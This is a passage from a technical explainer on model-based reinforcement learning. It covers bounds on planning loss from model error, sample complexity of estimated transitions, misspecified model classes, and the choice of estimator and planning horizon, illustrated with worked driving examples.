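In reality the main road is worth 100 and the back road is worth 66.9r. With r just above 0.505, the plan earns about 33.8 and loses about 66.2, which is 2D. All three conditions hold here, because the model undervalues the main road by 33.1, overvalues the back road by the same amount, and rates the two almost equally.

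The same construction works for other values. If r is just above 1 - gamma q/(1-gamma), the loss is arbitrarily close to 2D. If r equals that threshold, the two roads tie in the model, and a planner that breaks the tie the wrong way loses exactly 2D. This holds until gamma q/(1-gamma) reaches 1, where the threshold falls to 0 and 2D equals the largest possible value, 1/(1-gamma). Beyond that point, the planner chooses a back road with zero reward and loses the full 1/(1-gamma). The worst-case loss is therefore the smaller of 2D and 1/(1-gamma) for every gamma and eps, and any smaller bound has to use something else about the problem.

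| eps, at gamma = 0.99 | 3 eps/(1-gamma)^2 | 2 eps/(1-gamma)^2 | gamma eps/(1-gamma)^2 | 2D | Worst loss in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 30 | 20 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 0.005 | 150 | 100 | 49.5 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 200 | 99 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| 0.02 | 600 | 400 | 198 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| 0.05 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 495 | 142.4 | 100 |

For small errors, the clean linear bound is close to the exact bound. In the middle row, the clean linear bound rules out almost nothing, although the driver is guaranteed to keep a third of the value. The exact bound becomes vacuous at eps = 2(1-gamma)/gamma, twice the error at which the clean linear bound does. This threshold is 0.0202 at gamma = 0.99 and 0.222 at gamma = 0.9. The error at the junction is 0.3, which exceeds both values.

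*CyberWorld* (2026), on learned models for automated cyber defence, still uses the linear form. It bounds the error for one policy by 2 gamma Rmax eps/(1-gamma)^2 and applies that bound to both policies in the comparison. If its eps is a total variation distance, which is the more favourable reading, the result for the driver is 198. Replacing the linear bound with 2D would take one line of algebra.

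### The same loss from either error

Suppose the driver's model class contains only this faulty model. Then M-hat and M-bar are the same, eps_est is zero and eps_real is 0.01. The whole loss of 66.2 comes from the realisability gap, and more days of data will not reduce it. A misspecified class can therefore cause the full worst-case loss without any sampling noise.

We can add a better model to the class, one that gives the main road a 0.003 probability of a wreck and the back road a 0.003 probability of finding the perfect route and a 0.002 probability of a wreck. This model is 0.006 from the truth, so it becomes M-bar, and the old model is 0.004 away from it. If the driver has little data and still fits the old model, the total error is 0.01 and the loss is 66.2, as before. That loss comes entirely from estimation error, because in M-bar the main road is worth 77.1 and the back road 53.6,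 so a driver whose fit converges to M-bar takes the main road and loses nothing. The exact bound computed from eps_real = 0.006 alone would still allow a permanent loss of 45.8.

The errors can also partly cancel. Suppose the class contains the original faulty model and a second model that is right about the main road but puts the probability of a wreck on the back road at 0.02, when it is really 0.005. The second model is 0.03 from the truth and the faulty model is 0.01 from it, so the faulty model is still M-bar. The second model is 0.04 from M-bar. If a driver fits the second model from a small sample, the component errors are 0.04 and 0.01, but the total error is 0.03.

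That driver takes the main road and loses nothing. If more data then move the fitted model to M-bar, the total error falls from 0.03 to 0.01, but the loss rises from 0 to 66.2. The loss can therefore rise even though the bound falls as the model improves. A driver who planned for the worst environment within 0.01 of the faulty model would have stayed on the main road, but would also have been somewhat more cautious elsewhere.

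### Fixed horizons and single payoffs

Some tasks last a fixed number of steps, T, and do not discount. Lobel and Parr give the bound for this case too. With known rewards, no policy's value is wrong by more than

T - (1-(1-q)^T)/q,

while the linear version is eps T(T-1)/4. For eps = 0.01 and T = 100, these are 21.2 and 24.8. At T = 1,000 they are 801 and 2,498, and the most that a policy can earn is 1,000. The overlap argument is unchanged, and only the weights in the sum differ.

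Doubling the bound for one policy again gives a tight bound on planning loss, at least while qT is below 1. The driver's example needs one change, because the chance of finding the perfect route is worth less as the end approaches. When k days remain after today, set the back road's reward today to 1 - qk, plus a tiny amount to break the tie. The state must then include the day's number. Over 100 days with eps = 0.01, the plan loses 42.3, twice the bound for one policy.

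When the only reward comes at the end of the task, the bound has one fewer factor of the horizon, T. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, an agent rates a candidate action by simulating what follows and then estimating a final reward between 0 and 1. If each simulated step is off by at most q in total variation, the rating is off by at most min(1, Tq), plus any error in judging the final state. An agent that picks the candidate with the highest rating loses at most twice this total error.

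The overlap argument can replace the cap here too. With q = 0.005 and T = 100, it lowers the drift term from 0.5 to 0.394 and the doubled bound on the loss from 1, which is vacuous, to 0.79. The new bound still allows a large loss, but if the agent judges final states perfectly, it will not choose a candidate with a true value below 0.11 over one with a true value of 0.9.

Lobel and Parr also treat options, routines such as "drive to the next exit" that run for several steps before the agent decides again. They take the best policy built from ideal options and replace each option with an imperfect version. Suppose that the discounted probability of finishing in any particular state is off by at most delta, that there are N states, and that no option collects a reward above 1 or has its reward changed. The loss is then at most

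1/(1-gamma) - 1/(1-gamma+(N-1) delta),

where an earlier bound had N delta/(1-gamma)^2. With gamma = 0.99, N = 11 and delta = 0.001, the limit falls from 110 to 50. Discounting enters these probabilities directly, so an option that finishes in the right place but takes too long also counts as an error.

### When nothing guarantees that the task ends

In a *stochastic shortest-path* problem, the agent pays a cost at every step until it reaches a goal. There is no discount factor and no deadline, so the policy itself determines how long the task lasts. Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model*, proved a simulation lemma for such problems, which had appeared in nearly the same form in *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (2020). Let B be the policy's largest expected cost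 in the model, over all starting states, and let c_min be the smallest cost of a step. If eps is small enough, the policy's expected costs in the two MDPs differ by at most

7 eps B^2 / c_min.

The ratio B/c_min is an upper limit on the expected number of steps to the goal, so it serves as the effective horizon. The other B is the amount at stake at each step. The bound still has both factors of the horizon, but here the agent has to discover them because it does not know in advance how long a good policy takes.

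The condition that eps be small enough has no counterpart in discounted problems. Suppose a car waits for a gap in traffic and incurs a cost of 1 per second. In the model, a gap appears with probability 0.1 each second, so the expected cost of waiting is 10. A detour has a cost of 20, so the planner waits. If in reality no gap ever appears, the car waits forever and the loss is infinite, even though the model's L1 error is only 0.2.

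This example is also a counterexample to the lemma as printed. Tarbouriech and colleagues state the condition as eps B ≤ 2 c_min, which the car meets exactly, with 0.2 × 10 = 2. Their proof requires eps B ≤ c_min/2, which the car fails. Under this stricter condition, the same proof gives a constant of 2 instead of 7. The accuracy required by their main algorithm satisfies the stricter condition, so their guarantee still holds for tasks where every step has a positive cost.

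Tarbouriech and colleagues describe a policy that reliably reaches the goal as having its own kind of discounting, since the probability that it has not yet arrived falls exponentially with time. The comparison also explains the extra condition. In a discounted problem, the task definition fixes the chance of ending at 1-gamma, so model error cannot change it. When the task ends only at a goal, the agent has to learn that chance as one of the transition probabilities, and a small error can reduce it to zero.

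## How estimation error shrinks with data

The bounds so far take the model error as given. When an agent builds its model by counting, the amount of data determines how large that error is likely to be.

### Counting transitions

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s n times and uses the observed frequencies as its next-state distribution. Eriksson and colleagues quote a 2003 inequality by Weissman and colleagues for this case. If there are S possible next states, then with probability at least 1 - delta,

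L1(P*, P-hat) ≤ sqrt( 2 ln((2^S - 2)/delta) / n ).

The L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which the model overstates the probability of any group of next states. For one group chosen in advance, the chance that the model overstates the probability by eps/2 or more is at most exp(-n eps^2/2), by Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far an average of independent samples strays from its mean). The model can be wrong about 2^S - 2 groups, since it always gives the right probability for the empty group and the group of all states. The chance that it overstates the probability of at least one of these groups by that much is therefore at most (2^S - 2) exp(-n eps^2/2). Setting this equal to delta and solving for eps gives the formula.

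With 10 states, a failure probability of 0.01 and a target error of 0.03, n is 2 ln(1022/0.01)/0.03^2, or about 25,600 samples. Halving the target error takes four times as many samples. The sample size also grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, so with 1,000 states n is about 1.55 million.

These figures are for a single state-action pair, but the simulation lemma requires the error to be small at every pair. With two actions there are 20 pairs, and giving each a failure probability of 0.01/20 raises the requirement only to 32,300 samples per pair. Eriksson and colleagues instead add up the error limits of all the pairs and use the sum as their limit on eps_est. In this example the sum is 0.6, although no single error is above 0.03. Reducing the sum to 0.03 would take 400 times as much data, which the lemma does not require. The growth rate they give for the sum is also too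 small by a factor of sqrt(SA), where A is the number of actions, because they overlook that the pairs share the data.

The inequality applies only to a model that can match any observed frequencies. The company's blends of American and British traffic cannot, so the inequality does not bound eps_est when the fit is restricted to a model class that excludes the true environment.

### Why sampling noise costs less than the bound suggests

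With this inequality in the planning-loss bound, we need on the order of S^2 A/((1-gamma)^4 x^2) samples in total to keep the loss below x. Jamieson calls this the naive approach. It requires every next-state distribution to be accurate in L1 distance, which is more than planning needs.

Suppose an action leads to any of a million states with equal probability, and the agent tries it 1,000 times. At least 99.9% of the states never appear in the sample, so the L1 error of the observed frequencies is at least 1.998 out of a possible 2. But if the values of those states lie between 0 and 10, the average value in the sample is typically within about 0.16 of the true average. This is because the errors in individual probabilities aren't systematically related to the states' values, so they mostly cancel in the average.

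Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, proved how much this helps. They assume a generative model, a simulator that the agent can query equally often at every state-action pair. Planning in the empirical model then keeps the loss below x with about

SA / ((1-gamma)^3 x^2)

samples in total, ignoring logarithms and a constant that they leave unspecified. With n samples per pair, the loss is therefore of the order of (1-gamma)^-1.5/sqrt(n). Raising gamma from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the data needed for a given x by 1,000, compared with 10,000 under the naive approach. According to Jamieson, no algorithm can achieve a better rate on every MDP.

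In the proof, the average over sampled next states is reliable if their values are fixed in advance, but the agent computes those values from the same samples. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this dependence by modifying the MDP so that state s is a dead end with a fixed value u. The values in the modified MDP do not depend on the samples from s, so Hoeffding-type inequalities apply. Trying about 1/(1-gamma)^2 evenly spaced values of u ensures that one is close enough to the real value and adds only a logarithmic factor.

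The better dependence on the horizon comes from a variance argument that Azar and colleagues introduced in 2012. The sampling error in the average next value is about the next value's standard deviation divided by sqrt(n). At gamma = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100, so the standard deviation can be as high as 50. If it were 50 at each of 100 steps, the errors would add up to 5,000/sqrt(n), which is again quadratic in the horizon.

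Transitions cannot all have this much influence, because once one transition determines the whole future, later ones have no effect. Discounted by gamma^2 per step, the one-step variances add up to the variance of the total return, which is at most 1/(1-gamma)^2, or 10,000 for gamma = 0.99. Spread over 100 steps, that is a variance of about 100 per step, or a standard deviation of about 10, so the errors add up to roughly 1,000/sqrt(n). The exact calculation by Agarwal and colleagues replaces the 1,000 with sqrt(2/(1-gamma)^3), or 1,414.

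Later work extended the range of x for which the rate holds. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Azar and colleagues had proved the rate for planning in 2013, but only with enough data to estimate the whole transition function. Agarwal and colleagues removed that condition for losses up to 1/sqrt(1-gamma). *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proved the rate for every loss up to 1/(1-gamma). Its result holds from about SA/(1-gamma) samples, and with fewer than that no method can reliably beat a random guess. One of the paper's two algorithms adds tiny random amounts to the rewards to break near-ties between policies. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Zurek and Chen (2025) with showing that this step is unnecessary.

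### Why a wrong model class gets no such relief

A small example compares the two kinds of error. A car earns a reward of 1 every day until it breaks down for good, which happens with probability p each day. Its value is 1/(1-gamma+gamma p). Sampling noise causes the largest error in this value when p is about a third of 1-gamma, so the table uses that p for each discount factor.

| Error in the estimate of p | Error in value, gamma = 0.99 | Error in value, gamma = 0.999 | Growth |
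|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sampling error from a million observed days | 0.32 | 10.3 | 32 times |
| Fixed error of 0.00001 from the model class | 0.056 | 5.6 | 100 times |

When the horizon grows tenfold, the effect of the sampling error grows by a factor of 10^1.5 and that of the fixed error by a factor of 10^2. The effect of the sampling error grows more slowly because sampling noise is large only where the outcome is uncertain. If breakdowns are common enough to make the estimate noisy, the car is also likely to break down sooner, so the error affects less future reward.

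Counting never records an event that cannot happen, but a model class with too few parameters may force the model to predict one. In the previous section's worst case, the model predicts wrecks on a main road where none ever happen. That example attains the exact bound for systematic error, so no variance argument can improve the scaling for eps_real in general.

The performance-gap theorem multiplies both the realisability gap and the sampling noise by 1/(1-gamma)^2. This factor is appropriate for the realisability gap, at least when the gap is small, but pessimistic for sampling noise. The faster rate for sampling noise holds for unrestricted counting and does not automatically carry over to the estimation error of a constrained fit. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends its guarantees to misspecified classes, but it measures the gap by an average KL divergence (a comparison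 of log-probabilities) rather than the largest L1 distance.

### Choosing between a small class and a small gap

A smaller model class needs less data because there are fewer models to tell apart. When the company blends two countries' models with a single weight, every observation from any location helps estimate that weight. Even the largest possible error in the weight only replaces one country's model with the other's. At the junction, the American and British models are 0.2 apart in L1 distance, so eps_est there cannot exceed 0.2.

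The drawback is a permanent gap of 0.2 between the British model and Indian traffic. If the company instead counted how often Indian drivers give way, its typical L1 error would be 0.41 after 5 encounters, 0.20 after 20 and 0.02 after 2,000. A blend fitted to 5 encounters at this junction has an error of 0.2 about five times in six and 0.4 otherwise. The blend is usually more accurate at first, but counting becomes more accurate as encounters accumulate.

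Eriksson and colleagues describe an extension of their algorithm that chooses randomly between the blend and the observed frequencies, with probabilities that depend on their likelihoods and a prior weight. The frequencies always fit the data at least as well as the blend, because they maximise the likelihood without any restriction, so only the prior weight keeps the algorithm from favouring them when data are scarce.

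Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same choice for models that merge states. Suppose there are K merged states, the rewards are known and the least-observed pair of a merged state and an action has n samples. With probability at least 1 - delta,

planning loss ≤ 2/(1-gamma)^3 × [ gamma eps_real/2 + sqrt( ln(2KA/delta) / (2n) ) ].

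Here eps_real compares the probabilities of reaching each merged state, and the comparison model averages the original states, weighted by how often they appear in the data. The bound has three factors of the horizon because its proof uses the less direct route described earlier, through the error in the action values. Even-Dar and Mansour's lemmas also cover merged states, but their bound on the gap has only two factors of the horizon.

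The two terms are equal when

n = 2 ln(2KA/delta) / (gamma eps_real)^2.

Beyond this crossover, the gap makes up most of the bound, so even unlimited data would cut the bound by less than half. The horizon factors cancel, so the crossover depends mainly on the size of the gap.

The table uses an example with 10 merged states, two actions, gamma = 0.9 and delta = 0.01. Its first row uses the gap of the driving model that ignores whether the road is wet, which is an L1 error of 0.35 if half the data come from wet roads. The second column compares each model with a finer one that has no gap but splits every state in two, so it has half as many samples per state-action pair.

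| Gap, eps_real | Finer model has the lower bound from n = | Gap dominates from n = | Gap's share of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 37 | 167 | 315 |
| 0.03 | 5,100 | 22,800 | 27 |
| 0.005 | 183,000 | 819,000 | 4.5 |

The finer model becomes preferable with between a fifth and a quarter of the data it takes for the gap to dominate. An engineer who waits until extra data stop helping therefore switches to it too late. But no loss can exceed 10, so the bound is vacuous in the first two rows, where it is only a rough guide to which error is larger.

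The gap is unknown in practice, so Jiang, Kulesza and Singh compute the coarse model's action values and apply one value-iteration update using the fine model's estimates. If any value changes by more than sampling noise could plausibly explain, they choose the fine model. The resulting loss is at most the better model's bound multiplied by a factor of order 1/(1-gamma), even if both models are wrong. At gamma = 0.9, the factor is about 21. The test works only when the fine model is a subdivision of the coarse one, so it could not compare a blend of countries with an unrelated physics simulator.

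### Planning over a shorter horizon

An agent with little data can also keep its model and plan less far ahead. In their paper on the planning horizon, Jiang and colleagues compute the plan with a discount factor g below the true gamma and then judge it with gamma. For rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 - delta,

planning loss ≤ 1/(1-gamma) - 1/(1-g) + 2/(1-g)^2 × sqrt( ln(2SA N_g/delta) / (2n) ).

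The first two terms are the loss from neglecting distant rewards. The last is the effect of sampling noise, which now depends on the shorter horizon. N_g is the number of policies that could be optimal with discount factor g under some transition function, given the known rewards. If each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward, N_g is 1 when g = 0, because the optimal policy always takes that action. N_g never falls as g rises, and with 10 states and two actions it usually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A short horizon therefore leaves fewer policies that the planner could wrongly choose because of errors in the model.

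Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states, two actions and gamma = 0.99. The agent had 5 to 50 trajectories of 10 steps each, or an average of 2.5 to 25 samples per state-action pair. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. Even 0.65 corresponds to a horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 in the task. They found the same pattern in a search algorithm that samples possible futures from an accurate simulator. The best search depth was intermediate and increased with the number of samples.

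Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replicated the result on random MDPs and evaluated the bound. They report that the bound is smallest at an intermediate discount only when n is between about 50,000 and 900,000. The upper figure agrees with the formula, but the lower one does not, because an intermediate discount already gives a smaller bound than g = 0 at n = 1,000. At n = 50,000, with delta = 0.01 and their estimate of N_g, the bound is 99.0 at g = 0 and 92.1 at g = 0.9.

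Still, a guarantee of 92 out of 100 is of little use. In the largest experiment, with 25 samples per pair, the bound is lowest at g = 0, although the agents did best with a longer horizon. The bound correctly predicts that the best discount rises with data, but it is no use for choosing the discount's value. Jiang and colleagues had more success with cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and evaluates its plan in a model fitted to the rest. At every data size, the discount chosen this way gave a loss close to that of the best fixed discount they compared.

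*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that lowering the discount is equivalent to changing the model. Planning with a lower discount g gives the same policy as planning with the original discount gamma after mixing the estimated transitions with a jump to a random state, with weight (gamma - g)/gamma on the jump. Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to a 9% chance of a jump. The jump is equally likely after every action, so it affects the agent's choice only by making its influence on the future fade faster. Lowering the discount therefore adds a deliberate error to the model in exchange for less sensitivity to noise.

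Random actions can have a similar effect. Arumugam and colleagues had the planner assume that the agent would sometimes act at random, which makes it harder to tailor a plan to quirks of the model. An intermediate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as data increased.

A shorter horizon can also reduce the loss from a realisability gap. Jiang and colleagues credit Petrik and Scherrer with first showing this, in 2009, for approximation errors. In the previous section's driving example, let eps = 0.02 and the back road's reward be 0.5. A driver who plans with g = 0.99 takes the back road and loses 74.9. With g = 0.9, the wrongly predicted perfect route carries less weight, so the driver stays on the main road and loses nothing.

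Planning over a shortened horizon can miss distant rewards. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a task whose decisive reward arrives just after the shortened horizon ends. The truncated plan leaves out this reward, so the loss grows without limit as the reward increases. Capping rewards at 1 limits the loss, but even a perfect model would not prevent it.

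Recent learned simulators also work best with moderate horizons. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon of a trained model on four control tasks. The best horizon on each task was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, returns on three tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the standard setting of 6. Model error may not explain the whole drop, because the planner sampled a fixed number of action sequences, and longer sequences are harder to search.

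## Which model the learner ends with when the truth is unavailable

Eriksson and colleagues take M-bar to be the model that maximum likelihood converges to with unlimited data. Their proof assumes that M-bar is within eps_real of the truth. If the model class is misspecified, M-bar can be much further away, because maximum likelihood uses a different measure of closeness and need not pick the model nearest the truth.

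### What maximum likelihood minimises

A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed data. The logarithm of the likelihood is a sum with one term, ln P(s' | s, a), for every observed transition. With unlimited data, the average term for a state-action pair approaches the sum over s' of P*(s') ln P(s'). The model that maximises this average also minimises the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*,

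KL = sum over s' of P*(s') ln( P*(s') / P(s') ),

because the average and the divergence add up to a quantity that depends only on P*. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It grows quickly when the model gives too little probability to something that does happen, and it is infinite if the model gives that outcome probability 0.

Suppose a day on a main road ends safely with probability 0.99 and in a wreck with probability 0.01, written (0.99, 0.01). The class contains only two models, (1, 0), which gives wrecks zero probability, and (0.5, 0.5). Their L1 distances from the truth are 0.02 and 0.98. But the first has an infinite KL divergence, while the second has a divergence of 0.99 ln 1.98 + 0.01 ln 0.02, or about 0.64. Maximum likelihood therefore selects (1, 0) until the first wreck and (0.5, 0.5) from then on. There is an even chance of a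 wreck within 69 days, so more data soon make the fit much worse in L1 distance.

The plan also gets worse. Suppose the main road gives a reward of 1 each day until a wreck, and the train gives 0.2 each day. With gamma = 0.9, the true value of the main road is 9.17 and that of the train is 2. Under the model (0.5, 0.5), the main road is worth only 1.82, so the planner chooses the train and loses 7.17. Planning in the nearest model would have lost nothing. With eps_real = 0.02, the loss exceeds both the centred bound of 1.8 and the bound of 6 given by the published constant of 3.

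This class does not contradict the theorem, because Eriksson and colleagues allow every blend of the source models. A blend of 98% of (1, 0) and 2% of (0.5, 0.5) matches the truth exactly. But a class of blends can fail in the same way. Suppose the driver approaching the junction can give way, drive on, or stop and block the road.

| | Gives way | Drives on | Blocks the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian traffic | 0.49995 | 0.49995 | 0.0001 |
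| British model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| American model | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Blend with the highest likelihood | 0.5047 | 0.4953 | 0.00001 |

The British model is 0.0002 from the truth, and no blend is noticeably closer. But the British model assigns zero probability to blocked roads, which occur once in 10,000 encounters, so the maximum-likelihood blend includes about 1.2% of the American model. That blend is 0.0095 from the truth, more than 40 times the realisability gap.

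Let gamma be 0.5, so that a reward of 1 at every later step is worth 1 in total. Pulling out earns this total if the driver gives way and nothing otherwise, while the side road is worth 0.504 for certain. The planner expects 0.5047 from pulling out but gets 0.49995 on average, about 0.004 less than the side road is worth. This loss is small, but it exceeds the theorem's limit of 3 × 0.0002/0.25 = 0.0024, so the example contradicts the theorem as printed. The bound derived earlier still holds, because it takes M-bar to be the nearest model.

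### Repairing the theorem

The simplest repair is to keep maximum likelihood and redefine eps_real as the L1 distance from the truth to the model that the estimator converges to. The triangle inequality and the steps after it then work as before. In the junction example, this change raises the gap from 0.0002 to 0.0095.

Another repair uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits the L1 distance to the square root of twice the KL divergence. If the smallest divergence in the class is eps_KL, the bound on the permanent loss becomes

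gamma sqrt(2 eps_KL) / (1-gamma)^2.

At the junction, eps_KL is 0.00017, so the L1 distance is at most 0.018, about twice its actual value. On the main road, the inequality gives a bound of 1.13, compared with an actual distance of 0.98. Each of these examples has only one uncertain state-action pair. With several pairs, maximum likelihood minimises an average divergence weighted by how often each pair appears in the data, so the formula must use the fitted model's largest divergence over all the pairs.

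The square root also explains how the junction's small gap led to a much larger error. If two outcomes are about equally likely, an L1 error of d in their probabilities adds only about d^2/2 to the divergence. An error of 0.01 therefore adds about 0.00005, which the learner may accept to avoid a zero probability elsewhere.

An engineer can often prevent the worst failures by giving every outcome a small minimum probability. If (0.999, 0.001) replaces (1, 0) in the main-road example, its divergence from the truth is 0.014, compared with 0.64 for (0.5, 0.5), so maximum likelihood selects it. This requires the engineer to list every outcome that might occur.

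### Estimators that stay close in L1 distance

Some estimators compare models by their errors on sets of outcomes, so one unexpected event can't rule a model out. The *Scheffé test* chooses between two models, p and q. It takes the set A of all outcomes that are more likely under p than under q, and selects the model whose probability for A is closer to the observed frequency of A. On the main road, A contains only the safe outcome, which has probability 1 under the model without wrecks and 0.5 under the other. The observed frequency settles at 0.99, so the test selects the model without wrecks.

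Apart from sampling noise, the selected model is at most three times as far from the truth as the better one. Suppose p is the better model, at a total variation distance of d from the truth, but the test selects q. The observed frequency of A is within d of p's prediction, and it is at least as close to q's because the test selected q, so the two predictions differ by at most 2d. Since A is the set on which p and q differ most, q is within 2d of p and therefore within 3d of the truth.

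Yannis Yatracos extended this idea to larger classes in 1985. His estimator builds the set A for every pair of models and selects the model whose largest error over these sets is smallest. The factor remains 3, and Bousquet, Kane and Moran proved in 2019 that no method that must return a model from the class can improve on it in general. With such an estimator, the permanent part of the planning bound is at most 3 gamma eps_real/(1-gamma)^2. The main road's two-model class would give an L1 error of at most 0.06, however much data arrived.

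The estimator is hard to compute because it uses a set for each pair of models. A thousand models produce 499,500 sets, so the estimator has to check about 500 million probabilities. A class with three continuous parameters, each tried at 100 values, has a million models and 500 billion sets. Maximum likelihood can adjust the parameters step by step without comparing pairs of models. If a transition model shares parameters between states, the sets also have to contain whole transitions, and the guarantee covers an average over the data instead of the worst state-action pair.

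### How the horizon affects the fit

The length of the task can also determine which model maximum likelihood selects. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied this for next-token prediction, the method used to train language models. The learner fits a model that predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it, by maximising the sum of the log-probabilities. They looked for guarantees of the form

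error of the fitted model ≤ C × error of the best model in the class + a term that shrinks with data.

The error here is the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole sequences, which is the sum of squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities. C is the *approximation factor*.

If the class contains the true distribution, the first term is zero. With K models and n sequences, the error is then at most 2 ln(K/delta)/n with probability 1 - delta, regardless of the sequence length H. Under misspecification, C can be infinite, as it is on the main road. If the true probability of an item is never more than W times the model's probability, C is at most on the order of H ln(W)/delta. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the factor H ln(W) is unavoidable for this method, even with unlimited data.

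An example shows where H comes from. A car meets H drivers a day. Each gives way with probability 0.5 on clear days and 0.9 on foggy days, and 1% of days are foggy. Model A is correct on clear days but predicts 0.1 in fog. Model B is correct except for the first encounter of a clear day, where it predicts 0.99. Over whole days, A misplaces at most 0.01 of the probability, since it is wrong only in fog, while B misplaces 0.485.

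A's divergence is 0.0176 H, because every encounter in fog adds to it. B's stays at 1.60, because B makes only one bad prediction per day. Maximum likelihood therefore selects A at 50 encounters a day but B at 100, even though A is still wrong on only 1% of days.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that the rho-estimator achieves a constant C that does not depend on H. It compares every model with every rival on whole sequences, but replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio with a function that stays between -1 and 1. In the main-road example, a wreck counts 1 against the model without wrecks, while a safe day counts 0.17 in its favour. There are 99 safe days for each wreck, so the estimator selects the model without wrecks. Like Yatracos's estimator, it is impractical for large classes because it has to search over pairs of models.

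The rho-estimator takes little compute for a short list of models, however. Rohatgi and colleagues fit a model by maximum likelihood to each of several parts of the data, then use the rho-estimator on the remaining data to choose among the fitted models. This removes the factor 1/delta but not the factor H. They also prove that no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid a factor proportional to H. Their proof uses a model class with separate parameters for every step, in which the best model's error is only 2^-H.

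More computation can reduce the factor C, but probably only up to a point. For a simple class in which a linear function of fixed features determines each probability, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can bring C close to a constant, assuming a standard problem in cryptography is hard. When there are only two tokens, their algorithm can reduce C to about H/K by learning the sequence in blocks of K tokens, but its running time grows steeply with K.

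These results carry over only partly to transition models. If the next state replaces the next token and the policy that collected the data supplies the actions, the guarantees cover trajectories under that policy but not under the planner's new policy. The error measure also matters. The planning bound uses the largest L1 error, which is 1.6 for Model A and 0.98 for Model B because it ignores how rare fog is. By that measure, maximum likelihood selects the better model at H = 100. It would therefore be wrong to multiply eps_real in the planning bound by H. The lower bound for separate losses does not apply directly either, since a transition model usually has the same parameters at every step.

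### A bound that uses KL divergence directly

The planning bound can also use the KL divergence without converting it to an L1 distance first. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* derives such a bound for an agent that plans against a posterior, a collection of models weighted by how plausible the data make them. When the posterior contains just one model, this is the same as planning in a fitted model, and for rewards between 0 and 1 the bound is

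planning loss ≤ 2/(1-gamma) × sqrt( 1 - exp( -eps_KL/(1-gamma) ) ).

Here eps_KL is the fitted model's KL divergence, averaged over the state-action pairs a policy visits in the true environment and maximized over policies. With a full posterior, eps_KL is also averaged over the models.

In a misspecified class, eps_KL falls towards the smallest divergence of any model in the class as data accumulate, but never reaches zero. The permanent loss has the same formula as above, with an unspecified constant multiplying the divergence. This formula comes from the proof, whereas the printed theorem puts the square root inside the exponential, which would make the bound fall as the misspecification grew.

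When eps_KL is small, the bound is roughly 2 sqrt(eps_KL)/(1-gamma)^1.5, so it grows with the horizon 1/(1-gamma) to the power 1.5, compared with 2 for the L1 bound. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* compares it favourably with an earlier total-variation bound for this reason. But eps_KL and the L1 error can differ greatly in size. The table compares the two bounds for gamma = 0.99 and a model that puts 0.005 of the probability in the wrong place, which is an L1 error of 0.01.

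| Error in the model | KL divergence | KL bound | Exact L1 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 0.505 for an event with probability 0.5 | 0.00005 | 14 | 66 |
| Predicts 0.005 for an event that never happens | 0.005 | 125 | 66 |
| Predicts 0 for an event with probability 0.005 | infinite | 200 | 66 |

The KL bound is much better when the model is slightly wrong about a 50% chance. The worst-case driving example contains both of the other errors, and the KL bound is vacuous there, so the bound does not contradict the earlier result that the loss can grow with the square of the horizon. The bound is most useful when the model class assigns a reasonable probability to every possible outcome.

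### The closest model may not give the best policy

Even an estimator that always found the nearest model in L1 distance would not always lead to the best available plan. In one of the earlier driving examples, the nearest model was 0.01 from the truth and its plan lost 66.2, while a model 0.03 from the truth gave the best possible plan.

Joseph and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. *Representational bias* is the difference in value between the true optimal policy and the best policy that any model in the class produces. *Learning bias* is the difference in value between that best policy and the one the learner produces. The two add up to the planning loss from the task's starting state.

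In the original junction example with a side-road reward of 0.75, the loss of 0.45 is all representational bias, because the car pulls out whichever blend it plans with. When the reward is 0.82, the loss is 1.08 and is all learning bias, because the car would have taken the side road if it had planned with the British model.

To reduce learning bias, Joseph and colleagues developed *reward-based model search*, which treats the model's parameters as an indirect way of specifying a policy. For each parameter setting, the algorithm computes the optimal policy in the resulting model and estimates how much reward that policy would collect in the real environment. It then changes one parameter at a time, keeps changes that raise the estimate, and halves the step size when no change helps. The search starts from the maximum-likelihood model and from many random settings.

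The algorithm estimates a policy's reward from recorded data, without further trials. It starts an artificial episode in the task's starting state and finds the recorded transition closest to that state and the policy's chosen action. It then moves to the state where that transition ended, removes the transition from the pool, and repeats. The estimate is the average reward over ten such episodes. The model under test determines the policy but isn't used to evaluate it.

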